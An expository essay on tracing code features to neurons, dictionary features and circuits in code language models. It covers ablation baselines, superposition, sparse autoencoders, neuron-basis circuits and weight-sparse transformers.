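Setting a neuron to zero gives it a value it may almost never take. Suppose its activation averages 5.0 over all code and 5.2 over Python. Most of this activation is the same in every program, and later layers may depend on it as a constant. On Python code, setting the neuron to zero changes its activation by 5.2 on average. Setting it to its overall average changes the activation by only 0.2 on average, and removes only what distinguishes Python from other code. The neuron could look essential when set to zero and irrelevant when set to its overall average.

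For a language neuron, an average over all languages is better than one over Python alone because it removes the information about which language the file is in. An average over Python would keep that information and remove the differences between Python programs.

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, used averages for this reason. They studied ten code models, but switched off attention heads and whole MLP blocks rather than neurons. Each prompt ended with a comment naming a language, such as `# language: python`, so the next token had to open a function in that language. They measured the probability of tokens such as Rust's `fn` minus that of tokens such as Python's `def`.

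The researchers ranked the components by the effect of replacing each one's activation with its average, and kept the top 12 or the top 40. They then copied these components' activations from a Rust, C# or PHP prompt into a Python prompt, and narrowed the set to the components that produced most of the effect. They compared this smaller set with 30 random sets of the same size and corrected for the number of tests.

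The selected set beat the random ones in only 1 of 15 combinations of base model and language with 12 components, and in 6 of 15 with 40. CodeLlama with Rust was the only combination in which it won at both sizes. Copying the activations made a Python prompt favour the other language's syntax in 2 of 45 cases. Kumar and colleagues conclude that whether a behaviour looks localised can depend on choices that papers rarely report.

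This is compatible with the results of Yin and colleagues. Removing neurons that the model needs for writing Go is easier than making it write Go by copying a few components, and a search over blocks might miss language neurons scattered across many layers. But it shows how much a claim about location can change under stricter controls. The measurement also depended heavily on the prompts. The measure differed between a prompt in the target language and its Python counterpart by an average of about 1.6 with the artificial prompts, but only about 0.01 with ordinary code, where the model was rarely about to write a token that identifies the language.

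### What the label "Python" covers

Python and Go files differ in their indentation, keywords, library names and the colons that end Python's `if` lines. A set of neurons that affects Python could be involved in any of these. Suppose 200 of the 4,656 neurons help the model indent correctly. Without them, almost every Python program the model wrote would fail its tests, even if the logic were correct.

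Scoring by pass@3 makes such damage look dramatic, because one wrong token can fail a whole program. If a solution has 60 tokens and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, all 60 will be right in 55% of attempts. At 95% per token, the figure falls to 5%. A small loss of accuracy could therefore sharply lower pass@3. This may partly explain why the perplexity changes that Kargaran and colleagues measured look modest by comparison, although the two studies also selected their neurons with different scores.

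Counting each type of failure would help show what the neurons do. If most of the failed programs contained syntax errors, that would suggest the neurons are involved in Python syntax. If most ran but gave wrong answers, the neurons would more likely contribute to solving the problem. A model might also start writing in another language.

It is also unclear whether these neurons respond to the input or prepare the output, because in HumanEval-X the model reads the start of a Python function and continues it in Python. The neurons near the output that Kargaran and colleagues found exclusive to one language probably reflect what the model is about to write. A translation task could separate the two explanations. A Python neuron that responds to the input should be active when the model translates from Python to Go, and one that prepares the output should be active in the reverse direction.

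Removing thousands of neurons together makes the result even harder to interpret, because 50 of the 4,656 might cause nearly all the damage, or each might contribute a little. Switching off half of the set, then half of the half that mattered, would narrow this down. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on an English grammatical task.

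The ablations therefore support the second of the three claims that make up a trace, that the neurons affect the output, but only for groups of neurons. They do not test the first claim. PLS combines activation with gradient, so a neuron can score highly for Python even if its activation does not predict the language at all, as with neuron B. The ablations also do not establish the third claim, that the language of the input affects the output through these neurons. Establishing this would take a swapping test like the one Huang and colleagues used, with matching Go and Python programs as the source and the base.

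### Types, variable roles and brackets

Smaller code features make better tests because it is clearer how the model's behaviour should change when the feature changes. But the studies with the most detailed labels do not always intervene on the neurons. *CSP-Atlas* (2026) lists sets of neurons for 106 Python concepts in a small transformer with sparse weights. It separates neurons that respond to a construct such as a `for` loop from those that respond to the bare word `for`, which partly addresses the problem of neurons that only recognise spelling. But the study is purely observational, so we don't know which of these neurons the model uses.

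In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo switched off attention heads linked to variable types. In each of Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B, they found heads that, at a variable's name, always attend most to the token that gives its type, whether the code is in Python, Java or Go. They trained probes to predict the type from the residual stream after these heads, then set the heads' outputs to zero and tested the same probes again.

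In Llama 2, the Python probe's accuracy on Python code fell from 100% to 55%. The Java probe's accuracy on Java code fell only to 85%, and in Pythia only to 98%. The heads evidently carry some type information to the variable's name, but in Java code this information must also reach the name by another path.

This experiment measures what a probe can read and does not test what the model writes. The probes were also trained before the ablation, so a drop in accuracy can mean either that the information is gone or that it is now in a form the old probe cannot read. Distinguishing the two requires training a new probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends this in its title and warns in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity.

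In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) looked at what models write and studied the roles that variables play in a program, such as stepping through a list, adding up values or keeping the best value so far. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations using a few active units from a large learned set. Each unit corresponds to a direction across many neurons. The researchers added the direction associated with a role to the residual stream while a model solved short Python problems.

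In one example, the addition turned a function that only returned 0 into a working search that tracked the most frequent item. In another, it replaced a correct test for whether one string contains another with a test for equality, and the program then passed one test instead of three. The additions often changed the roles in the program but made the code less correct. When Vasson and colleagues counted only changes that came with passing tests, the additions had no clear overall advantage over random directions. Without that comparison, the successful examples would have looked like good evidence that the model uses the directions to write correct code.

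There is more evidence about single neurons for closing brackets than for any other feature. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models lines such as `print(str(str(123` and checked whether they produced the right number of closing parentheses. The models' tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so each model has to choose among the four. All seven models managed one and two parentheses, but most did badly on three and four.

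An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Rai and colleagues multiplied this vector by the unembedding matrix to see which of the four tokens the neuron promotes. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama promotes three or four parentheses when its activation is positive, and a single one when it is negative. Its activation averaged −1.04 when the line needed one parenthesis and 1.29 when it needed four, so on average it promotes the correct token in both cases. But a positive activation raises the scores of both `)))` and `))))`, so the choice between them depends on other components.

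This is closer to a trace than anything in the language studies, because it connects a specific property of the input to one neuron's activation, and that activation to specific output tokens. The missing step is to switch off the neuron or swap its activation and see whether the answer changes. Rai and colleagues instead amplified groups of highly ranked neurons, which did little or nothing, particularly in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying 60 neurons had no effect on the task with three parentheses, whereas amplifying five attention heads raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The neurons may need to work together with other components, or they may contribute too little.

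The search may also have missed some neurons. Rai and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small has 9,216 MLP neurons, which is 12 layers times the 768 dimensions of its residual stream. But each MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, so the model has 36,864 MLP neurons.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) also studies bracket completion, but intervenes on groups of directions. It describes a 24-dimensional part of the activation space that encodes which brackets are still open and of what type. Removing this part from the outputs of the components that write to it lowered the model's accuracy at choosing the closing bracket from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

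That effect is large, has a suitable control, and concerns a precise feature of the input. But the 24 dimensions need not correspond to any 24 neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that intervening on a neuron is a special case of intervening on a direction, where the direction is one of the network's own axes.

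## Is a single neuron the right unit to trace to?

A direction in activation space is a weighted sum of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for every other neuron. Tracing code features to individual neurons works well if the model stores each feature in a single neuron. If it stores features along directions that combine several neurons, a researcher can find a real connection between a neuron and a code feature and still misjudge what the neuron does.

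### Rotating the two-neuron layer

Take again the layer in which neuron h₁ is 1 if the program has a buffer named `buf`, and h₂ is 1 if a bounds check is missing. Detector A outputs 4h₁ − 2, so it responds only to the name. Now suppose that the layer stores the same sum and difference as before, each divided by √2:

h₁′ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

h₂′ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

Dividing by √2 keeps all lengths and angles the same, so this is a rotation of the layer by 45 degrees (strictly, with one axis flipped as well). With adjusted output weights, detector A computes 2√2h₁′ + 2√2h₂′ − 2, which gives the same output as before for every program. The last column shows its output when an engineer sets h₁′ to zero:

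| Program | h₁′ | h₂′ | Detector A | Detector A with h₁′ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `buf`, check missing | 1.41 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| `buf`, check present | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 | 0 |
| other name, check missing | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2 | −4 |
| other name, check present | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Before the ablation, the name raised detector A's output by 4 and a missing check had no effect. After one neuron was zeroed, the name raised the output by only 2 and a missing check lowered it by 2. An engineer who saw only the second result might conclude that detector A normally responds to bounds checks.

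An engineer can still trace the name to the output through a direction that combines both neurons. The sum (h₁′ + h₂′)/√2 equals the old h₁, so the engineer can remove the name by subtracting only the component of the layer's vector in that direction. For the first program, this changes the vector from (1.41, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). Detector A's output falls from 2 to −2, while detector B, which relies on the missing check, still outputs 2.

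### More features than neurons

Neuron h₁′ is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features. An engineer could solve this by rotating the axes back, because this layer has two features and two neurons. Rotation can't solve it under superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. CodeBERT's residual stream has 768 coordinates, and a model of code could usefully record far more properties than that, such as which of thousands of library functions a program calls. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, consider superposition the likely reason many neurons in language models are polysemantic.

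Suppose the two neurons also have to store whether the program calls `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking its length. One solution is to place the three features 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| buffer named `buf` | 1 | 0 |
| missing check | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| call to `strcpy` | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can read each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's row and adding the products. If the program has only the buffer, the result is 1 for `buf` and −0.5 for each of the other two, which is correct once negative results are treated as zero. If the program has the buffer and also lacks the check, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The readings are then −1 for `strcpy` and 0.5 for each of the two features present, which is weaker than 1 but still correct. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to zero,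 and the layer can't distinguish this program from one with none of them.

Superposition uses fewer neurons but makes features interfere with each other, so it works best when features rarely occur together. No rotation can give each of the three features its own neuron. Neuron 2 has a positive activation for the missing check and a negative one for `strcpy`, so even a perfect record of its activations would not justify a one-word label.

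### Which coordinates favour features?

The parts of a transformer read from and write to the residual stream by multiplying vectors by matrices. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted those matrices to match, every coordinate would hold a different mixture of features, but the model would produce the same outputs, just as detector A did. The model's computation therefore gives us almost no reason to expect a feature to line up with coordinate 365 rather than with a mixture of coordinates.

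This is a serious problem for the neurons that Sharma and colleagues named in CodeBERT, because all of them are residual stream coordinates. It also fits what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where random directions produced recognisable patterns as often as single neurons did. The argument isn't quite conclusive, since CodeBERT's layer normalisation rescales each coordinate separately, and common training algorithms also adjust each weight separately. Some coordinates could therefore be special, but a researcher would have to compare them with random directions to show this.

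The units in the middle of an MLP are different because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs first by the formula above gives (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotated network gives a different output, so the choice of axes matters. Arora and colleagues use the established term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture encourages features to align with. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* describes MLP layers as one of the few places in a transformer with a privileged basis.

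Features still may not align with individual MLP neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) presents a method for splitting MLP neurons' weights into several interpretable directions, each associated with its own group of words. An MLP neuron is a better candidate for a trace than a residual stream coordinate, but it can also have several meanings.

### Sparse autoencoders

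Many researchers respond to superposition by looking for the mixed directions themselves. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Vasson and colleagues used to study the roles of variables. It learns from a model's recorded activations. Liu and Deng write it as

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector at one point in the model. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector z, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The decoder uses the remaining entries to build x̂, an approximation of x. Each entry of z is a dictionary feature. Its column in the encoder determines when it activates, and its row in the decoder is the direction it contributes to x̂.

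A common training objective is

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ|z|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes dictionary features towards zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active.

In the example with three features and two neurons, an ideal dictionary would have three entries, one for each row of the table. Suppose the encoder computes the readings described above and sets negative ones to zero. A program with only the buffer gives z = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds its activations exactly. A program with the buffer and a missing check gives z = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right two entries are active, but the decoder adds their directions up to (0.25, 0.43), which is half the true activation vector of (0.5, 0.87).

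Researchers can ablate a dictionary feature in the same way as a neuron. Liu and Deng set the feature's activation zᵢ to zero, which subtracts zᵢ times the feature's decoder row from the residual stream. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they ablated dictionary features that promote a cluster of related tokens, such as "frozen", "freezing" and "freezer". Removing one changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. The medians for other dictionary features of matched size were 0.02 to 0.13.

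However, only about a quarter of the dictionary features in the Gemma 2 models passed Liu and Deng's test for promoting such a cluster. That share depends on thresholds they chose by inspecting examples, and the remaining features may have other functions, such as directing attention. Still, this result means a sparse autoencoder doesn't produce a list of neatly labelled concepts.

### The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

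The best-known dictionary feature for code comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature, one of about a million in its dictionary, was active on a misspelt variable name in a short Python function. It was also active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Division by zero, array overflow, and adding a string to a number also activated it. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

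They then steered the model by fixing the feature at chosen values. When they set it to a large positive value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. With a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the mistake. In one case, after they added a prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly. They described this result as sensitive to the details of the prompt.

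This evidence goes further than the evidence for the neurons named in CodeBERT, because it covers both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the output. But it consists of a small set of demonstrations, with no count of the errors the feature misses. The steering used values outside the feature's normal range, so it doesn't show how much the feature contributes to ordinary predictions. Because the feature responds to both misspelt names and array overflows, it couldn't be used to tell which of the two a vulnerability detector relies on.

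### Dictionaries are approximations

Tracing to a dictionary feature means tracing to part of a second network, whose features may differ from those the model uses. The most obvious difference is the reconstruction error, the part of x that x̂ leaves out. Arora and colleagues count this uninterpretable error as a disadvantage of dictionaries, since a circuit may need it to reproduce the model's behaviour.

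Cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the outputs of MLP layers, have a similar problem. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, the best transcoder reached a token accuracy of only 59%, which Goodfire described as consistent with earlier results.

The features also depend on how researchers train the dictionary. With a larger dictionary, a single feature for string literals might split into separate ones for file paths, web addresses and file modes. Changing the sparsity penalty or the random start can also change the features. An engineer who reports a "string feature" therefore has to name the dictionary it came from, whereas anyone with a copy of the model can find the same neuron.

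Splitting can also lead to absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" feature that stays inactive on algebra because the dictionary has a narrower "algebra" feature. This lowers the sparsity penalty, since one feature is active instead of two. In code, a string feature might stay inactive on `'r'` and `'wb'` because a file-mode feature covers them. As with a neuron, a list of the string feature's top tokens would not show this gap.

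Tian and colleagues measured how often dictionary features fail to activate on inputs they should respond to. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The method doesn't use a written description of the feature, so an inaccurate description can't make the feature look insensitive.

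They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. Of the 1,347 that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. With only ten passages per feature, chance may explain some of the 82. A feature that activates 80% of the time would score 0.5 or less in about 3% of cases, but it would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

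The generated passages seem to have been fair tests. When people compared the originals with generated passages that had failed to activate a feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable, versus 83% for real activating passages.

Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. They had to exclude 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million, some because they activated too rarely, so the averages describe quite different shares of each dictionary. The texts were general rather than source code, so the rates for code features could be better or worse.

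### Circuits of MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues take these problems as a reason to reconsider neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they argue that MLP neurons can explain a model's behaviour with circuits as small as those from sparse autoencoders. They say earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders because researchers used the wrong neurons and a weak attribution method.

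The "wrong neurons" are the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged axes because the matrix W₂ has already mixed the units together. Arora and colleagues use the MLP's units before W₂ mixes them.

Their main benchmark tests subject–verb agreement in English. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should continue with "are" and "is". The benchmark uses four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun or a clause between the subject and the verb. For each pattern, the researchers used 300 pairs to select neurons and 40 others to test them. The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the other form.

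Each neuron v gets an attribution score from the two sentences x and x′ in a pair:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

The first factor is how much the neuron's activation changes between the sentences, and the second is how strongly the activation affects the choice of verb. Averaging over the pairs gives the ranking.

Integrated Gradients, the usual way to make such estimates more accurate, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, which took ten backward passes in this study. Arora and colleagues instead use RelP, which needs one. RelP doesn't change the model's predictions, but it simplifies the gradient calculation by treating nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers. For example, Llama's activation function multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. If that number is 0.9, RelP treats the function as multiplication by 0.9.

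Llama's MLP also multiplies two values together, which would double the scores. If the values are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each value by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP halves the gradient at this step so the scores add up to the output.

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues keep the k neurons with the highest scores and set the rest to their averages in the original model. They then calculate

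faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the measure when every neuron is at its average. Suppose the full model favours the correct verb by 5 points, the fully ablated one by 1 point, and the circuit by 4.6 points. The faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same ratio after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. It should be close to zero, because otherwise the remaining neurons can still do the task.

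In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with comparable results. With Integrated Gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons (the abstract gives the order of magnitude, about 100) were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count includes a neuron once for each token position where it appears, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. The 200 are a tiny share of the model's MLP neurons, which number about 459,000 at every position.

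The factor of 100 is strong evidence for the argument about axes, because the MLP's output is a linear transformation of its units. The tie with sparse autoencoders is less certain, because better dictionaries might yield smaller circuits. Those tested were existing ones, eight times as wide as the activations they reconstruct. RelP also helped neurons more than dictionary features. It slightly improved the circuits for dictionaries trained on MLP outputs but not those for the residual stream. Similarly, *RelP* (2025) reports that, in the very small text model Pythia-70M, RelP's circuits of dictionary features were only about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients.

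On a broader benchmark, RelP and a simpler gradient method both average 0.08, where lower is better, and RelP's average is slightly worse when calculated from the listed scores without rounding. These results don't quite support Arora and colleagues' claim that RelP is also the best attribution method on this benchmark. The benchmark ranks whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so it is indirect evidence about neurons.

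Paired sentences are hard to find in ordinary text, so the researchers repeated the main test with single sentences, measuring each activation from zero instead of from its value in a second sentence. With Integrated Gradients, MLP units again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other options, and RelP reduced the number of neurons further.

Arora and colleagues made few changes to their headline claims between versions of their paper. In the abstract of the January 2026 preprint, they wrote that their method "locates causal circuitry". In the later version for ICML, a machine learning conference, they wrote more modestly that it "surfaces causally effective neurons". The later version also refers readers to a follow-up paper that automates neuron labelling, a task that still took a lot of manual work.

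### How interpretable are the neurons in a circuit?

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a circuit of 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

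Changing the activation of just one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this kind. A single MLP neuron can therefore play a clear part in a specific step of a model's reasoning. But the 23 hand-picked neurons make up only 9% of the Dallas circuit, and the researchers had already manually removed 12 other neurons from their circuits.

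The neurons in the grammar circuits are often polysemantic, even though the circuits are small. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Neuron 13476 in layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural words in other languages.

In both cases, the sign separates the meanings, so a researcher could treat the positive and negative sides as two units, as the automatic descriptions that Arora and colleagues used do. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* supports this practice, finding that the negative side of a small set of neurons plays an active role in language models. Studies of code models don't always consider the negative side. Kargaran and colleagues counted a neuron as active only when its value was above zero,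 so their method would miss a neuron that takes strongly negative values on Go and slightly negative values on everything else.

In deeper layers, labels based on nearby tokens may also leave out the earlier text that caused a neuron to activate. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026), a follow-up study, sampled 128 MLP neurons from each layer of Llama and estimated how much each earlier token contributed to their highest activations. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. For a deeper neuron that activates on closing brackets, the cause could be an opening bracket several lines above.

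*ADAG* groups neurons that have similar causes in the input and similar effects on the output. A language model then writes a description of each group, and a second model uses the description to predict the group's scores. On the state capitals task, predictions of the groups' effects had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.65 when the predictions used descriptions written by people. For the groups' causes, the two averages were almost equal, at about 0.78.

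The groups overlap considerably. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfect separation, Arora and colleagues report 0.07 for 16 groups and 0.19 for 64. Grouping helps with neurons that share a function, but the researchers had to choose the number of groups, and others could choose differently. The dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder is a similar choice.

### From English verbs to programs

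Arora and colleagues studied agreement, state capitals, addition, antonyms in several languages, and what a model assumes about its user. None of these tasks involves source code, so their count of about 200 neurons for choosing between "is" and "are" doesn't indicate how many a model needs to detect a missing bounds check.

The argument about privileged axes carries over because it concerns the architecture. Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the models that Kargaran and colleagues and Yin and colleagues searched for programming-language neurons. Both groups included MLP units, so rotation is a weaker objection to their results than to those for CodeBERT. Arora and colleagues tested only models that generate text, so the circuit sizes they found may not apply to encoders.

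The scoring method could also fix a flaw in the language studies. Yin and colleagues' score could make neuron B a "Python neuron" even though its activation was 2.0 in every language. The paired method multiplies the difference between two activations by the gradient, so neuron B would score zero on matching Python and JavaScript programs, because 2.0 − 2.0 = 0. A neuron gets a high paired score only if the change in the input affects the neuron and the neuron affects the output, so the score is a quick estimate of mediation. The single-input version loses this advantage because it compares the activation with zero instead of with the activation on a matching program.

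Suitable pairs of programs are easy to produce for some code features. For the earlier pair with `i < count` and `i <= count`, m could be a vulnerability detector's score for "vulnerable" minus its score for "safe". Adding a missing check inserts extra tokens and shifts everything after them, so the researcher has to decide which positions in the two programs correspond.

After ranking the MLP neurons in this way, the researcher could swap the top neuron's activations between the two programs, then those of the top ten, and then the part of the layer's vector along a direction fitted to many such pairs. If only the last swap changed the verdict, the trace would identify a direction, and naming any one neuron would be misleading. The researcher would also need to test random directions in the same layer as a control, because fitting a direction allows many more options than choosing a single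 neuron. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead describes training models with few connections so that neurons and residual stream coordinates match concepts more often.

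## Can the whole route from input token to output be traced?

A complete trace would include every component and connection between a token in the program and the model's output. This quickly becomes unmanageable in an ordinary transformer, because each MLP neuron can read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025, ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained new code models in which almost all of these connections are missing.

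### A model with few connections

The models are small decoders similar to GPT-2. They learned from Python code that GPT-4 and GPT-4o base models had generated, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive. At each training step, after the optimiser updates the weights, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if only two weights in the row (0.9, −0.1, 0.3, −1.2) could be kept, the row would become (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2). A zero weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

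The model starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights usually falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point. They left one part dense, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

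The limit on weights also gives the coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels, a special status they lack in an ordinary transformer. Detector A from the earlier example needs one connection before the rotation and two after it. A dense model can use either version equally well, but a model with very few weights does better if each feature has its own channel.

This sparsity differs from the kind used in a sparse autoencoder. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that activation sparsity makes each feature active only occasionally, whereas weight sparsity removes most of the connections between features. Weight sparsity also removes interference weights, which are side effects of superposition and have no useful purpose. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability publication,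 reports finding such a weight in a trained transformer. In that transformer, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a researcher can't find the important connections in a dense model just by looking for large weights.

### Pruning the model to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to open a file with `'r'` or `'w'` depending on the file's name. In another, it has to follow a loop variable with `in` or a colon, depending on whether the loop began with `for` or `while`.

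For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single MLP neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single residual channel at a point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

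To choose the nodes, the researchers gave each one an on/off switch and trained the switches while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The training minimised

loss = task loss + c · k

where k is the number of nodes left on and c sets the penalty for each. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation over the training text. A switch has no useful gradient, because a small change in its parameter usually changes nothing, so the researchers used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The switches have the same settings for every prompt and every token, which gives one circuit for the whole task.

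The target was a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token (e⁻⁰·¹⁵). Gao and colleagues ran the pruning 256 times for each model and task in search of settings that would reach this target with few nodes. They also rescaled the pruned model's output scores, but write that they are unsure whether this step is principled.

### How the model closes a string

In the simplest circuit, the model has to complete `print("hello` with `")` and `print('hello` with `')`. Its tokenizer treats each pair of a parenthesis and a quotation mark as one token. The route has four steps:

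1. The embeddings of `("` and `('` write to different residual channels.
2. The MLP in layer 0 reads these channels. Its neuron 985 is positive for both tokens, so it detects an opening quote. Its neuron 460 is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records the type of quote.
3. Head 82 in layer 10 uses the quote detector to decide where to attend, and copies the quote type from there to the last token.
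4. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and then averages the tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match. Here the query is effectively a constant. If it is 4, and the neurons take the simple values below, the head computes:

| Token | Key (quote detector) | Value (quote type) | Query × key | Attention weight |
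|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.96 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The output is 0.96, so the model closes the string with a double quote. If the opening token were `('`, its value would be −1 and the output −0.96. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one Gao and colleagues describe. They tested the claim about the query by holding it constant on all kinds of training text. This raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did.

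The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, lists five residual channels among the circuit's parts. The two neurons and the head's two channels (one for matching and one for the value) have 41 edges in all, 32 of which play no part in this task but might matter in others. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following the edges, without knowing the task in advance.

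This is much stronger evidence than a list of top tokens because it covers the token that sets the neuron's value, the component that reads the value, and the output that changes as a result. The researchers also tested their descriptions of the nodes by replacing activations by hand. As with CodeBERT's neuron 47, a list of top tokens for neuron 460 would show only its positive side.

The sign matters for other neurons in these models too. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe a public tool for browsing one of the models, with separate automatic labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. One neuron is most positive on the keyword `for` and most negative on the function `sorted`. They warn that this work has not been fully validated.

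A node's role in one task may also differ from its role elsewhere. Gao and colleagues checked how the string circuit's nodes behaved on ordinary training text. The channel where head 82 writes its output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. However, they chose this example for its clarity, and only some of the nodes kept a single meaning across the text.

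### Counting brackets and remembering types

In a second task, the model has to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. Each opening bracket activates a detector. A head in layer 2 averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far and writes the result to residual channel 1249 as a measure of nesting depth. If the depth is high enough, a head in layer 4 writes to another channel that raises the score of `]]`.

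An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |

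Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in practice. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`. On long nested lists, the full, unpruned model failed to predict `]]`, and its failures tracked the activation of channel 1249. This is good evidence for the circuit, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes on inputs unlike those they had used to find it.

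Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't unique to sparse models. The dense models may use the same averaging method, but longer inputs can be harder for other reasons, so these failures don't show that the dense and sparse models use the same circuit.

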